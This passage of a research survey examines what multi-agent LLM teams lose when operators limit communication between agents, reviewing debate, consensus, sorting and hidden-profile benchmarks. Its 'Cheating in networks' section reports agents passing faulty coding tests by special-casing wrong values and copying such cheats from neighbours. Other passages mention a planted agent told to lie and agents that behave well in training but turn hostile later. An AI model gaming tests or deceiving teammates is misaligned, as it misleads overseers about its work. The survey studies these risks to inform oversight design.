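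An operator who limits communication for safety, however, would not choose links by their usefulness, so random cuts are a better guide to the tax. In a small test with four GPT-3.5 agents, removing 10% to 30% of the links at random raised accuracy by up to 2.83%. Removing half the links at random among five fully connected GPT-4 agents lowered the score on all six benchmarks. The average fell from 86.6% to 84.1%, a tax of 2.8%, similar to what Gou and Liu found for a fixed ring. The losses ranged from less than 1 point on MMLU and GSM8K to 5.6 points on SVAMP, one of the math sets.

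It is less clear how much choosing the links carefully adds. Shen and colleagues found AgentPrune's graphs no better than random graphs of moderate density in tests of how answers spread. But in their accuracy comparison with GPT-4o, AgentPrune averaged 88.1% and random graphs 85.3%.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues also tested teams with one hostile agent, instructed to lie and mislead the others. On MMLU, the hostile agent lowered the full graph's accuracy from 83.1% to 78.4%. With AgentPrune, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 83.9%. In one GPTSwarm team, AgentPrune removed every link to and from the hostile agent.

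This is encouraging evidence that selective cuts can contain a bad agent with almost no loss of performance. But the agent lied from the beginning, so it could be identified from the training questions. An agent that cooperated during training and turned hostile later would keep its links. The method also requires knowing which answers are right, which is much harder for open-ended work.

### Slow and fast networks of people

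The loss of variety matters most on problems that take many attempts, where a group can settle too early on a mediocre solution. Social scientists studied this long before language models existed, and two of their best-known results seem to conflict.

Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated agents searching for the best solution on a rugged landscape, where many solutions are better than all their close variants but far from the best overall. Each agent copied its best neighbor if that neighbor's solution was better than its own, and otherwise tried a small change to its own solution. In a fully connected network, everyone soon copied the same early success and abandoned other lines of search. When agents were linked only to near neighbors, good solutions spread slowly while distant agents kept exploring, and the group did better in the long run.

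*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 online experiments with groups of 16 people. Networks that spread information quickly did better, even on a type of problem that researchers had expected to favor slow ones.

| | Lazer and Friedman | Mason and Watts |
|---|---|---|
| Who searched | Simulated agents | People |
| Networks compared | Everyone linked, or near neighbors only | Eight arrangements with three neighbors per person |
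| Typical copying | The best neighbor's solution | Apparently, a solution several neighbors shared |
| Better network | Slow, in the long run | Fast |

The networks in the human experiments all had the same density, 3/15 or 0.2, and differed only in the lengths of the paths between people. The result therefore supports short paths but is weak evidence for adding links.

*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reproduced both outcomes in simulated groups of 100 agents, in ten networks, by changing how the agents copied. Slow networks did better when agents copied the best performer they saw, and fast networks did better when agents copied the most common solution. Copying the most common solution slows the spread of a new idea because several agents have to adopt it first, so a fast network reduces variety less.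 This explanation fits the human experiments, in which people were disproportionately likely to copy a solution when two or three of their neighbors had it.

People don't always do better in fast networks, however. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* reports that groups with slow networks found significantly better solutions in every trial of a data science competition.

The effect of adding links also depends on what agents send along them. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, simulated groups of 16 agents with different skills. An agent could copy a neighbor's solution or ask its neighbors what improvements they could see to its own. When agents only copied, adding links lowered the group's average performance, and the best solution in a fully connected group was worse than the best found by agents working alone. When they only collaborated, adding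 links raised performance across the range from a link density of 0.125 to 1.

For language models, this suggests that the tax depends on how agents use their messages. Instances of one model debating the same question can mostly only copy each other, which fits the low tax on the ring. Agents with different tools or knowledge can point out steps their teammates would miss, so they stand to lose more from sparse links. The simulations use simple rules, though, and real agents can switch between copying and collaborating within a single message.

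### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Bad behavior can spread along the same links as bad answers. Vaid tested this with programming problems in which one test expected a wrong value, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong value for that one input. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

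In small teams with a shared record of past work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Results also differed greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

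The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked for five rounds and saw the code six neighbors had submitted in the previous round, with no label showing whether it had passed. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the experiment, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those with none.

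Some agents evidently found the cheat on their own, because the planted agent had only six neighbors. At most six of the 191 other live agents, or 3%, could have seen its cheat by the time 11% were cheating. Watching others fail may have contributed, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none of those with an empty record. The 44% and 2% figures may therefore include some agents that would have cheated regardless of their neighbors. The small-team experiments controlled what each agent saw, so they are stronger evidence that seeing a cheat causes agents to cheat. The spread also depended on the task, since all 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem followed the rule.

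Vaid varied the arrangement of the links but not their number. Each agent had six neighbors, which gave the networks a density of only 0.024, far below that of any debate team discussed so far. Cheating spread anyway, so a low density does not guarantee containment. Cheating reached 26% of agents when neighbors were also linked to one another and 34% when the links were random, which makes paths shorter. That difference fits the idea that slower networks contain bad behavior better, but the experiment had little power to detect it.

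As a rough calculation, if 10% of agents cheat and are scattered at random, an agent with six neighbors has a 47% chance of seeing at least one cheat. The chance is 19% with two neighbors, as in a ring, and practically 100% in a fully connected network. Since seeing one cheat is often enough for cheating to spread, a ring should slow the spread considerably.

But links also carry warnings. When the planted honest agents, who made up a quarter of each network, posted messages that the test was faulty, cheating reached 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. If a warning reaches only an agent's neighbors, going from six neighbors to two lowers the chance of receiving one from 82% to 44%. Cutting links would then reduce exposure to both cheats and warnings, though somewhat more for cheats. An operator could avoid losing warnings by giving agents a separate channel for reporting problems.

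Complete isolation doesn't remove the problem either, because someone still has to combine the agents' work. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models in ways that encouraged cheating on coding tests. The cheating passed to other agents, including stronger commercial models, and could survive the step that combines several candidate answers. Any procedure that selects answers by the visible tests will count a cheat that passes them as a success.

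Cheating can also distort measurements of the capability tax. Suppose a coding benchmark contains faulty tests and the agents in an open team learn from one another how to pass them. The open team's score rises although its code is no better, so a sparse team that cheats less appears less capable. Experimenters can guard against this by checking a set of hidden tests for errors and scoring both teams on them.

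## Agreement and other network tasks with 4 to 100 agents

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on five problems from the theory of distributed computing, such as choosing a leader or making sure that neighbors take different roles. These problems arise only when there are several agents to coordinate. They therefore test sparse communication in a way that math debate does not, since an agent in a debate can solve the problem without reading any messages.

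### The five tasks

Each agent knows the total number of agents and the names of its neighbors. In every round it can write a separate message to each neighbor, who reads it in the next round. After the last round each agent gives a short answer, and the group passes only if all the answers are consistent with one another.

| Task | What the group must achieve | Whose information matters |
|---|---|---|
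| Coloring | Every agent joins one of several groups, and no two neighbors join the same one | Nearby agents |
| Matching | Agents pair off with neighbors until no two unpaired agents are neighbors | Nearby agents |
| Vertex cover | Some agents become coordinators, so that every link has a coordinator on at least one end, with no coordinator to spare | Nearby agents |
| Leader election | Exactly one agent declares itself the leader | Everyone |
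| Consensus | All agents choose the same value, 0 or 1 | Everyone |

The number of rounds a group needs for the last two tasks depends on the network's diameter, *D*, which is the number of links on the shortest path between the two agents farthest apart. Information moves one link per round, so it takes up to *D* rounds to reach everyone. The diameter is 1 in a fully connected group, 2 in a star and 50 in a ring of 100.

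For the other three tasks, the theoretical minimum that Grötschla and colleagues cite grows with log\* *n*, the number of successive logarithms needed to reduce *n* to 1 or less. With base-2 logarithms, log\* *n* is only 4 for 100 agents.

The benchmark allows 2*D* + 1 rounds for leader election and consensus, which is enough for a question to cross the whole network and the answer to return, with one round left over. In the main tests, the three local tasks had four to six rounds, depending on group size.

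### Small sparse networks

Grötschla and colleagues tested groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents on three kinds of network. Small-world networks have tight local clusters and a few shortcuts between them. Scale-free networks have a few hubs with many links. Delaunay networks connect points scattered on a map to nearby points, so they have no shortcuts.

Consensus was easy for the better models of mid-2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed in every run, while Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed in 69%. The gap was wider in leader election, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100% and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 19%.

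The local tasks were harder, although information doesn't have to travel as far. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, solved 62% of coloring problems, 75% of matching problems and 73% of vertex cover problems. A single clash anywhere in the network means failure on these tasks.

Missing links do not explain all the failures. In one vertex cover run, four agents could all message one another, so the group needed three coordinators. Three agents had already worked this out when the fourth announced that the network was a star with itself at the center. Two of them believed it, and the group ended up with one coordinator and several uncovered links. In one run of the matching task, two neighbors told each other early on that they were pairing with other agents. Both pairings fell through, but the two neighbors never messaged each other again and finished without partners.

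With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell steadily as networks grew from 20 to 100 agents, and was near zero on all five tasks at 100. These tests varied the size and kind of network but didn't compare each one with a fully connected group, so they don't measure the capability tax of sparse communication.

### Adding a fully connected group

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) made that comparison as part of MAFBench, a set of tests for the software frameworks that run teams of agents. They used one language model and the same prompts throughout, and changed only the network, for groups of 4, 8, 16, 50 and 100. The round limit was again 2*D* + 1, though groups of up to 16 had at least eight rounds for the local tasks. Each setup ran once. At 100 agents, the results were as follows:

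| Task | Small-world | Scale-free | Delaunay | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloring | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.81 | not tested |
| Matching | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Vertex cover | 0.81 | above 0.81 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Leader election | failed | failed | succeeded | failed |
| Consensus | failed | failed | failed | succeeded |

Consensus gives the clearest case against sparse communication, because only the fully connected group agreed consistently at every size. Taken at face value, the results imply a 100% capability tax on the three sparse networks of 100 agents. The fully connected group ran for three rounds, the limit for a network of diameter 1, so its agents may have agreed sooner.

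Leader election also depends on information from every agent, yet the fully connected group succeeded only when it was very small. The Delaunay network succeeded at medium and large sizes.

Some of this is probably chance. In leader election, the four-agent small-world network had a limit of three rounds, which implies a diameter of 1, so it was fully connected too. It failed, while the four-agent group labeled as fully connected apparently succeeded. Two runs on the same four-agent network can evidently end differently, so a single run of 100 agents deserves similar caution.

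The coloring scores look like the best news for sparse networks, but they are less impressive than they seem. Orogat and colleagues describe coloring as pass or fail. A single run cannot score 0.98 on that basis, so the figure must include partial credit, presumably for each link without a clash. Partial credit is easy to earn by guessing. The number of groups in the task is one more than Δ, the number of neighbors that the best-connected agent has. If every agent picks a group at random, the expected share of links without a clash is

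1 − 1/(Δ + 1)

Guessing this way would score 95% in a scale-free network whose largest hub has 20 neighbors, close to the 97% in the table. In a Delaunay network where no agent has more than ten neighbors, guessing would score 91%, better than the agents' 81%.

AgentsNet shows how much the choice of score matters. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 86% on coloring the smaller networks when given partial credit, but solved only 32% of the problems completely. The vertex cover scores in MAFBench are also generous. They don't penalize unnecessary coordinators, so a group in which every agent volunteered to be one would pass.

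### How sparse networks can cost more

The sparse groups failed to reach consensus and used more tokens than the group that succeeded. The diameters below follow from the number of rounds.

| Network, 100 agents | Diameter | Rounds | Tokens used for consensus | Tokens per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 | 3 | 2.6 million | 870,000 |
| Scale-free | 5 | 11 | 5.7 million | 520,000 |
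| Small-world | 7 | 15 | 10.7 million | 710,000 |
| Delaunay | 9 | 19 | 18.3 million | 960,000 |

Part of the explanation is that a sparse network needs more rounds to spread the same information. Gou and Liu calculate that a debate of *R* rounds among *n* agents takes *Rn*(*n* − 1) messages if every agent reads every other, and at most *Rnk* if each agent reads *k* others. A sparse group therefore sends fewer messages only if it needs less than (*n* − 1)/*k* times as many rounds. In a ring of 100 agents, where each agent reads two others, the break-even point is 49.5 times as many rounds.

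Suppose each of the 100 agents has information that all the others should know. The fully connected group can share it all in one round with 9,900 messages. The ring needs 50 rounds of 200 messages, or 10,000 in total, so it saves no messages. The same is true for a ring of any even size *n*, which uses *n*² messages, compared with *n*(*n* − 1) for full connection.

A star, which is about as sparse as the ring, does the same job in two rounds with 198 messages. The 99 other agents write to the coordinator in the first round, and it sends each of them a digest in the second. So the extra rounds and messages come from long paths, and an operator can avoid them by using a sparse network with short paths. MAFBench's "star" was a fully connected group, standing in for a hub that shows everything to everyone, so MAFBench did not test this kind of star.

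The number of messages cannot explain why the Delaunay network used more tokens even per round. A Delaunay network of 100 agents has at most 294 links, while the fully connected group has 4,950. The likely reason is that the agents reread old messages. In AgentsNet, which supplied the tasks, each prompt contains the agent's whole chat history, so a message from the first round adds to the cost of every later round. With *k* neighbors and *R* rounds, an agent processes about

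k × (1 + 2 + … + R) = kR(R + 1)/2

messages in total. That gives 594 for an agent in the fully connected group (99 neighbors, three rounds) and about 1,100 for an average agent in the Delaunay network (just under six neighbors, 19 rounds). A ring of 100 would have a limit of 101 rounds, and each agent would process about 10,300 messages, 17 times as many as with full connection. The instructions and the agents' own writing add to these totals.

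Much of this burden is avoidable. Agents could keep a short summary of what they have heard instead of the full history, though the summary might omit something important. Another option is to add links only when they are useful. *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) reports a live test in which five agents planned a software design. Switching between a ring and full connection according to how much the agents disagreed was more efficient than either arrangement alone. But an operator who adds links for efficiency whenever agents disagree gives up the limit on communication at those moments.

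### Enough rounds, but no agreement

Orogat and colleagues attribute the failures to the networks. They argue that consensus requires information from every agent within a limited number of rounds, and that sparse networks split into clusters that cannot merge. Their pictures of the final answers do show stable borders between clusters of 0s and 1s. However, the limit of 2*D* + 1 rounds was more than enough for information to cross every network.

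A simple rule would have produced agreement in *D* rounds. Each agent picks a value and sends it to its neighbors with its own name. From then on, it adopts the value attached to the alphabetically first name it has heard, and passes on both. After *D* rounds, the first name in the whole group has reached everyone, and all the agents hold the same value. The sparse groups had enough links and time to do this, so they lacked a shared method.

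Less suitable methods can take much longer or fail altogether. If agents copy the majority around them, two neighbors in a ring who agree with each other never change their minds, as in the earlier example of six agents with a shared mistake. If agents instead move gradually toward the average of their neighbors' views, they do agree eventually, but news drifts back and forth on its way across the network. *6G Reasoning Agent Societies* (2026) reports how long groups of 9 to 196 agents take to reach a consistent state:

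- On a path, where agents form a line, the time grew with the square of the group's size, from 0.5 seconds to more than 200.
- On a grid, it grew in proportion to the size, from 0.06 seconds to 1.1.
- On expanders, which are sparse networks with short paths and no bottlenecks, it stayed between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds at every size.

Gou and Liu give a sufficient condition for averaging to work even if the links keep changing. The links used in any *B* consecutive rounds, taken together, must let information travel from every agent to every other. The agents' levels of confidence should then move toward a common range. This supports the view that sparse groups can agree in principle, but the condition doesn't limit how long agreement takes, and Gou and Liu treat the language models' departures from simple averaging as limited noise.

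The effect of network structure also depends on how much the agents remember. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran 432 simulations of a game in which 16 language-model agents try to settle on a common name. Longer memory delayed a stable outcome in decentralized networks and hastened it in centralized ones. An experiment that fixes the agents' memory and varies only the links may therefore unintentionally favor one kind of network.

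The choice of model probably matters most. In AgentsNet, agents using one of the better models reached consensus almost every time on sparse networks of up to 16 agents, and results on leader election ranged from 19% to 100% across models on the same set of networks. That range is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Orogat and colleagues, who found that sparse networks fail and argue that topology, rather than the agents' intelligence, governs coordination. The evidence for a large tax on consensus comes from one model, and a better one might find the simple rule.

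### When the links are part of the problem

There is a more basic difficulty with using these tasks to measure a capability tax. The tax compares two teams doing the same job with different links. But three of the five tasks are about the links, so changing the network also changes the job. The definitions in AgentsNet make this plain:

- In coloring, neighbors must join different groups. A fully connected group of 100 therefore needs 100 groups with one agent in each. In a ring of 100, three groups are available and agents only have to differ from two others.
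- In vertex cover, a fully connected group of 100 needs 99 coordinators. A star needs only one.
- In matching, agents may pair only with their neighbors. Each link is both a channel for messages and permission to form a pair.

Removing links from a coloring network also removes some of the constraints, so success on a sparse network doesn't show what the group lost by having fewer links. When a group splits up web searches or programming jobs, the potential conflicts are the same whoever can talk to whom. Two agents that edit the same file still conflict if the operator stops them from exchanging messages, and they can no longer warn each other.

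The matching results also don't establish that dense communication does harm. At 100 agents, the fully connected group scored 0.42, while two of the sparse networks scored 0.68. But every agent in the fully connected group could choose among 99 partners, and the round limit gave it three rounds to negotiate, compared with 11 and 15 for those two sparse networks. The larger choice or the shorter time could explain the low score. It is still a poor result, because every agent knew all the names and could have proposed pairing them off in alphabetical order.

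The Delaunay network's score of zero is doubtful for a different reason. Its matching run has the same token count and running time as its consensus run (18.283 million tokens and 1,400 seconds), which suggests a copying error.

A fair test of matching would keep the list of permitted pairs fixed and vary only which agents can exchange messages. Tests of coloring and vertex cover would likewise need to keep the conflict graph fixed and vary a separate communication graph.

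Consensus and leader election do not have this problem. Success depends only on the agents' answers, so the task is the same on every network. The cost comparison for consensus is also still valid, and the fully connected group did better in it despite having the fewest rounds. The networks still differ in one way, because a fully connected agent's list of neighbors is also a complete list of the group. An operator could give agents in a sparse network the same list without adding channels.

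### Agreement that an operator can supply

Even the valid comparison may overstate what a company would lose. The agents in the consensus task have no starting values or evidence that the decision must reflect. They only need to choose the same answer, so an instruction to answer 0 would solve the task without any messages. An operator can similarly appoint a leader before the work begins. The tax is harder to avoid when the right decision depends on what different agents learn during the work.

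This measure of capability also conflicts somewhat with the purpose of the limit, because an operator who restricts communication to stop agents from settling on an aim of their own wants some kinds of agreement to fail. The persistent clusters in the sparse networks, which lower the benchmark score, might therefore be good for safety.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) tested groups of up to 100,000 agents, all running Llama 3.1 70B, on random networks where each agent had four neighbors. When the agents had to settle on "young" or "old", they all reached agreement, in a median of 64 rounds with 1,000 agents and 79 rounds with 100,000. The largest network had a density of only 0.00004, but path lengths in a random network grow very slowly with its size. When the choices were "more" and "less", only 10% of the runs with 1,000 agents reached agreement,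 and none did with 5,000 or more.

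## Tasks in which each agent holds part of the information

Limits on communication should hurt most when the right answer depends on facts spread across agents. An agent that holds one page of a hundred-page record can't work out what is on the other 99, so it can't make up for a missed message by thinking harder, as an agent in a math debate can.

### How much information has to cross

Communication complexity is the study of how little information separate parties can exchange and still compute an answer together. Andrew Yao founded the field in 1979. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to rank tasks for teams of language models by difficulty.

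Suppose 100 agents hold ten numbers each, and all of them need to know the largest of the 1,000. As in the earlier example of 100 agents sharing what they know, a star needs 198 messages and a ring needs 50 rounds. But each agent only has to send the largest number it has seen, including its own, so no message contains more than one number.

Sorting requires far more communication. The same agents must now rearrange their numbers so that agent 1 ends up with the ten smallest, agent 2 with the next ten, and so on. If the ring is split into two halves of 50 neighboring agents and the numbers start in random places, about 250 of the 500 numbers in each half belong in the other half. Only two links join the halves, so each has to carry about 125 numbers in each direction. In a fully connected team, 2,500 links join the halves, and only about one in ten has to carry a number in each direction.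 Better instructions would not help the ring much, because a list of random numbers has no short summary.

Agents also have to pass facts on reliably. In a ring of 100 agents, a fact must pass through 49 others to reach the agent on the opposite side. If each of them relays it 95% of the time, the fact has an 8% chance of arriving from each direction and a 16% chance of arriving from at least one. In a star, an equally reliable coordinator would deliver it 95% of the time.

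### Thirty tasks with divided data

Silo-Bench, the test that Liu, Yang and colleagues built, has ten tasks at each of three levels:

- In aggregation tasks, such as finding a maximum, one agent can collect a short result from each of the others. A star suits these tasks.
- In neighbor tasks, such as computing running totals, each agent mainly needs something from the agents next to it. A chain suits these.
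- In shuffle tasks, such as sorting or multiplying matrices, any agent may need data from any other.

The researchers ran every task with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 agents, three open models and three communication channels, for a total of 1,620 experiments. Depending on the channel, agents sent direct messages to recipients they chose, broadcast every message to the whole team, or read and wrote shared files. They knew the size of the team and that no agent could solve the task alone. They had up to 100 rounds and decided for themselves what to share. The success rate is the share of agents that submitted the right answer.

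DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models, succeeded on 62% of aggregation tasks, 35% of neighbor tasks and 12% of shuffle tasks. Its average success rate across all tasks fell from 61% with two agents to 18% with 100. Its success rate on shuffle tasks fell from 36% with two agents to zero with 50.

Larger teams also had more data to process, since each agent's share stayed about the same size. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave one agent all the data and calculated

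relative coordination cost = 1 − S(team) / S(one agent)

This has the same form as the capability tax, but it measures the loss from dividing the data, not the loss from removing links. The results for GPT-OSS-120B were as follows:

| Task type | Agents | One agent with all the data | Team | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 15% |
| Aggregation | 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 33% |
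| Aggregation | 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 46% |
| Neighbor | 2 | 90.0% | 62.0% | 31% |
| Neighbor | 10 | 73.3% | 22.0% | 70% |
| Neighbor | 50 | 30.0% | 6.0% | 80% |
| Shuffle | 2 | 80.0% | 41.0% | 49% |
| Shuffle | 10 | 60.0% | 9.0% | 85% |
| Shuffle | 50 | 26.7% | 0.0% | 100% |

The rows for ten agents are more informative than those for 50, because a single agent given all the data for 50 agents usually failed too. A single agent given all the data for ten could solve most of the shuffle tasks, and dividing that data among ten agents removed nearly all of this ability.

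The choice of channel mattered less, and the best one depended on the model:

| Model | Broadcast | Direct messages | Shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.4% | 38.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 4.5% | 10.5% | 9.5% |

With broadcast, which amounts to full connection, DeepSeek scored 1.5 points higher than with direct messages, while the other two models scored about 6 points lower. These figures are weak evidence of how much limiting communication hurts performance, because agents using direct messages could still write to anyone.

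### Open channels that agents did not use

In teams of 100, DeepSeek agents sent an average of 0.14 messages per ordered pair of agents over a whole run, counting each read of another agent's file as a message. At least 86% of the possible one-way channels therefore carried no messages. An operator could have closed most of the channels without changing the result, but would have had to know in advance which ones the agents would need.

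Which agents wrote to each other depended on the task. When 20 agents looked for a maximum, nearly all the messages went to one agent, which had become the coordinator without being appointed. For running totals, agents wrote mostly to their neighbors, and for sorting, nearly everyone wrote to everyone else. A fixed ring, where agents can write only to their neighbors, would suit the running totals but would prevent the agents from all writing to one coordinator to find the maximum.

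Relying on one central agent, as a fixed star does, may also cause failures. On shuffle tasks, every run in which one agent received far more messages than average failed, while a third of the other runs succeeded. Liu, Yang and colleagues think the central agent could not handle so much data. They did not assign coordinators at random, so other differences between the runs may have contributed to the failures.

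They also examined about 300 runs to see why teams failed. In 37% of them, an agent submitted its answer before hearing from enough others. One did so after contacting 28 of 100 agents. In 30%, agents submitted conflicting answers. In 29%, an agent had received all the data it needed and still got the answer wrong, in one case submitting 619 instead of 620. Some runs had several of these problems.

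Liu, Yang and colleagues conclude that agents are good at exchanging information and bad at combining it. The runs with complete data support this, but the most common failure was stopping too early, which is a failure to collect information. The researchers also cite DeepSeek's scores on aggregation tasks, which were 88% with partial credit and 62% for exact answers. But answers close to the right one could earn partial credit, and an agent can often get close without all the data. Lack of space was rarely the problem, since DeepSeek agents filled an average of 7.5% of their context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

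These failures make it hard to measure how much a limit on communication would reduce performance. A team that barely uses its links loses little when an operator removes them. On shuffle tasks with 50 agents, the open team already scores zero, so no limit could lower its score. A low capability tax in such a team would reflect how badly the open team works more than how little agents need to communicate.

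### Facts that only one agent knows

Agents in Silo-Bench know that the others hold data they need, but in practice an agent may not realize that it knows something the others don't. Psychologists study this situation with hidden-profile tasks, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. Everyone in the group receives facts that favor a wrong option, while the facts that point to the right one are split among the members. The group can find the right answer only by pooling what each member knows. But Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) recount in *Consilience* that people tend to talk about what several of them already know, so discussion often strengthens the group's first impression.

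*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate a village to. They all know that West City and East Town are ready to receive people and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

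Averaged over 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Dividing the facts therefore reduced accuracy by 63% relative to the single agent. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 67% in groups and 98% alone with all the facts. Human groups also did worse on the three tasks where people were tested, scoring 39% after discussion compared with 60% for people who had received all the facts.

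More rounds of discussion did not reliably help. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 11% after five rounds, 23% after 15 and 13% after 20. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by only 1 point in groups of seven. This is weak evidence that adding agents makes it harder to pool information, because the decline was uneven, with groups of six gaining 20 points, and the larger groups worked on different tasks, with only five tasks for each size.

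Every agent could read all the others' earlier messages, so missing links cannot explain these failures. Li, Naito and Shirado found that the agents could combine the facts once someone had mentioned them, but did not mention them all. Making each agent disclose everything it knew in its first message raised accuracy on 18 tasks from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Merely instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was less effective, giving 47% accuracy on three tasks.

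A milder procedure produced much of the same gain. In each of two rounds, every agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarized the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 groups scored 80% this way and Gemini-2.5-Flash groups 73%.

These results suggest a simple way to keep agents apart on small tasks. Each agent can disclose all its information in one message, so the operator could collect the facts from isolated agents and give them to a single agent to decide. This would fail if the combined data were too much for one agent, as in the larger shuffle tasks, or if agents had to hear from one another before they knew what to look for.

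### Choosing who speaks next

Babu and colleagues kept the shared discussion but controlled who spoke and for what purpose. Their method, Consilience, repeats these steps:

1. Each agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is.
2. The program measures six features of the discussion, including how much the agents disagree, whether the last message added new evidence, and whether the group is becoming confident too early.
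3. A controller chooses what to ask for next: a challenge to the leading answer, an explanation of a disagreement, a new fact, or a contribution from an agent that has said little.
4. The program tries out each possible request in a separate copy of the discussion. It replaces the controller's choice if another request works much better.
5. The agent that disagrees most handles challenges and explanations, and the agent that has spoken least supplies facts. Everyone reads the new message.

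With a simple rule-based controller, Consilience averaged 83% on HiddenBench across 12 models. Agents that took turns in a fixed order averaged 26%, and agents that received all the facts but did not discuss them averaged 70%. The best controller matched or beat the full-information result for every model except the smallest.

A group with divided facts can beat agents that have all of them, perhaps because the agents with full information had to find what mattered in one long prompt and could not correct one another. In the steered groups, evidence arrived one message at a time and agents had to defend their answers.

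The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the steered groups probably answered a different selection of questions. Nearly all their scores are multiples of 1/45, while the other groups' scores are multiples of 1/195, which fits three runs of all 65 tasks. This difference is unlikely to explain a gain of 57 points, but it makes the lead over full information less certain. The trial copies also use extra computation that isn't counted in the length of the discussion.

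Consilience adds no links, since agents read one shared transcript with or without it. Removing the request that brings in quiet agents reduced accuracy more than removing any other single type of request. Better organization can evidently matter more than additional communication. A sparse team with a good controller might beat an open team without one, but both teams would need the controller for a fair measurement of the capability tax.

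### When agents read fewer peers

Some experiments divide the information among agents and vary who reads whom. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 12 HiddenBench problems with 24 agents, all copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B. A formula set how many peers each agent could read and favored the most prominent peers. The researchers also put a confidently wrong agent in the most prominent position.

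Accuracy was up to 64 points lower with narrow reading than with wide reading, because nearly all the agents were reading the wrong agent. The drop disappeared without that agent, and mostly disappeared when the formula gave less weight to agents that already had many readers. With that change, accuracy under narrow reading rose from 10% to 61% during a discussion.

The danger therefore seems to come from all the agents reading the same source, which can happen in a star but not in a ring. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues did not test a ring, and correct facts would also spread slowly in one.

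In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) gave each agent a small piece of a flag and asked which country the flag belonged to. Agents talked in random pairs, broadcast their guesses to everyone, or reported to a manager that saw no piece of the flag. In teams of eight, GPT-4o did better than GPT-5.4 when agents talked in pairs, and GPT-5.4 did better with broadcast. GPT-5.4 managers were right 57% of the time, compared with about 48% for GPT-4o managers.

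When GPT-4o agents talked in pairs, accuracy peaked at 16 agents. Larger groups more often split between the right country and one with a similar flag, much as the sparse networks in the consensus task split into clusters of 0s and 1s. Pairwise exchange may therefore work less well as a team grows. However, the partners changed at random, so communication was less restricted than in a ring.

Performance also depends on where the important facts are. *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making* (2026) mathematically analyzes a network of 50 agents, five of which have the best evidence. The deciding agent loses more information when those five are far away, and none of their evidence when they are its immediate neighbors. An operator who knows which agents hold the important facts could use this to design a sparse network with a low tax, but often nobody knows that until the work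 is finished.

A link that supplies a missing clue in one task may expose private information in another. *Topology Matters* (2025) compares how private information leaks between agents in six arrangements, including a chain, a ring, a star and full connection. It describes full connection as having the greatest potential for spreading information.

There is also a theoretical reason why reading fewer peers could help. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model a group in which almost everyone starts with the wrong answer. An agent that disagrees with the majority around it hides its view with probability *c*. If it does, it adopts the majority's answer as its own with probability *a*. Otherwise, disagreement moves agents toward the right answer at a net rate *γ*. In each round, the number of agents with the right answer is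 multiplied by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The correct minority grows only if this value is greater than 1, which requires *c* to be below γ/(γ + a). With *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.6, the threshold is about 55%. If agents hide their disagreement more often than that, discussion does not correct the group's mistake.

The threshold exists only when agents read at least three others. An agent that reads one other agent faces no majority, so a single correct message can persuade it. Sparse links could therefore protect a correct minority that would adopt the majority's view in a dense group. The model covers only odd numbers of peers, to avoid ties, so it doesn't directly describe a ring, where each agent reads two others.

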